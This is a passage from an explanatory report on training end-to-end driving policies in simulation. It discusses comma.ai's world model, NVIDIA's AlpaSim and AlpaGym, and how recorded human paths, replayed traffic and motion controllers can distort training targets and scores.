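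comma.ai's planner has the most privileged information of all, because it receives part of the future. When a human driver changed lanes in a recording, nothing in the earlier images may have indicated it. The company handles this by giving the policy a signal before each lane change, in training and on the road.

A recorded path can also become a bad target when the policy's timing differs from the human's. Suppose a human turned left just before an oncoming van arrived. If the policy reaches the junction two seconds later, the same path leads in front of the van. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes the general problem that some states a policy reaches are harder to recover from than others, and some give noisy corrections. Keeping the car near the recording avoids most bad targets, but it gives the policy little practice at correcting larger errors. Yadav and colleagues checked whether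 their targets caused violent corrections and found fewer sudden changes in acceleration than with ordinary training, though only over six-second drives.

For this reason, the Lao Siji team took little from the human drives in its closed-loop training. When they cloned the recordings of the training scenes directly, the score fell by 0.071. Using the human's pace as a speed target had no clear effect on the score but led to more collisions and road departures.

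Errors in the simulator are the hardest to notice because developers train and often test the policy in the same simulator. For example, replayed traffic can't react to what the policy's car does. The Lao Siji team tried making the policy stop exactly where the human had stopped, for exactly as long, and saw no clear benefit. If the car set off slightly late after the stop, the replayed vehicle behind drove into it.

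The software that turns plans into movements can also distort results. On highways, one of Da Col and colleagues' student models often planned speeds far below its current one, and AlpaSim's default controller turned the implied braking into a swerve. A controller that accounted for the limits of tyre grip raised that student's score from 37.1 to 50.6 percent with no further training. The gain of 13.5 percentage points is twice the student's advantage over the RoaD-based method.

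comma.ai's world model has errors of its own. When the company forced the simulated car half a metre to the side, the generated images showed a smaller shift. A policy trained on such images could learn to correct too strongly, because a real half-metre offset would look larger than the ones it practised on.

### What comma.ai and NVIDIA say about their own practice

comma.ai expects world models to keep improving with more data and computing power, and to produce better policies than redrawn images do. In its published tests so far, larger world models trained on more recordings generated more accurate images, but the resulting policy steered about as well as the one trained on redrawn images.

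NVIDIA's position on reinforcement learning is less settled. In the RoaD paper, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, called it "impractical for end-to-end driving" because rewards are hard to design and realistic simulation is expensive. But in a 2026 post, NVIDIA promotes AlpaGym, software that connects AlpaSim to reinforcement learning so that a driving model can learn from the consequences of its own actions. Developers define the rewards from AlpaSim's measurements. The post doesn't compare training on rewards with training on corrected drives.
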